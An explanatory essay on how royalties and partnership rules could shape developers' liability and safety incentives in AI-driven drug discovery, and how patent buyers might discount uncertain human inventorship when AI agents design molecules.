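PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes OpenAI's idea as sharing risk instead of just selling computing power. The main risk is that the research fails and OpenAI never recovers the cost of the models. Injury claims are a separate risk, and a royalty alone would probably not make OpenAI liable to the liver patients, just as licensing a patent does not make a university liable.

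Closer involvement could change that. Under the Uniform Partnership Act, which most US states have adopted in some form, sharing profits usually creates a presumption that two companies are partners, while sharing gross sales does not by itself make them partners. Partners are generally liable for wrongs committed in the course of their joint business. If OpenAI helped choose the compound and split the profits, the patients' lawyers could argue that it was the drug company's partner and therefore liable. A developer can reduce this risk by buying shares in the drug company, as Schrödinger did with Nimbus, because shareholders can normally lose only what they invested.

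Even without liability, a royalty could make a developer more careful. Suppose its royalties on the liver drug would be worth $300 million, with a 4% chance of losing them to a safety withdrawal. An alarm for toxic readings that cut that chance to 2% would be worth $6 million to the developer. Without a royalty, the developer might earn the same fees whether or not the drug was safe. But once the drug was on sale, a developer that found the liver reading in an old log would risk its own royalties by telling anyone.

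### Whether doubt about the inventor lowers a patent's price

Buyers of patents could also reward good records. If they priced doubtful inventorship as a separate risk, as Atamewan proposes, the $300 million patent in the earlier example, with its 10% chance of a challenge, would have these values:

| What the records show | Chance of surviving a challenge | Value of the patent |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist designed the molecule | 95% | $298.5 million |
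| Very little | 70% | $291 million |
| The agent designed the molecule | 20% | $276 million |

Unlike a challenger in court, a buyer doesn't have to prove that the patent names the wrong inventor. It can treat missing records as a bad sign and offer $276 million. A seller whose chemist really designed the molecule would therefore want to show the evidence. If buyers behaved this way, a company that expected to sell its patents would lose much of the advantage of keeping poor records.

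Nixon Peabody advises patent owners to make sure that every claim has a human inventor, 商傳媒 reports, so a buyer would need to check the claims one at a time. Chang (2026) suggests that even this may not settle whether a claim has a human inventor, because human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate. In that case, some of the discount would remain however good the records were.

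These are arguments about how buyers should behave, and no well-known sale shows that they do. A discount would be hard to detect. Most drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, so a buyer's view of the trial results can move the price by hundreds of millions of dollars, while a thin record lowers the value by $9 million in this example. The seller can also guarantee in the contract that the named inventors are correct and agree to repay part of the price if they are not, which would leave the headline price unchanged.

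Buyers' questions before a patent sale might be better evidence than the prices they pay. If buyers started asking for AI agents' logs after the Patent Office changed its guidance in November 2025, and sellers kept fuller logs in response, that would be evidence that patent values affect record-keeping. Companies normally keep these requests confidential, but law firms and brokers that handle many sales could publish anonymous counts.
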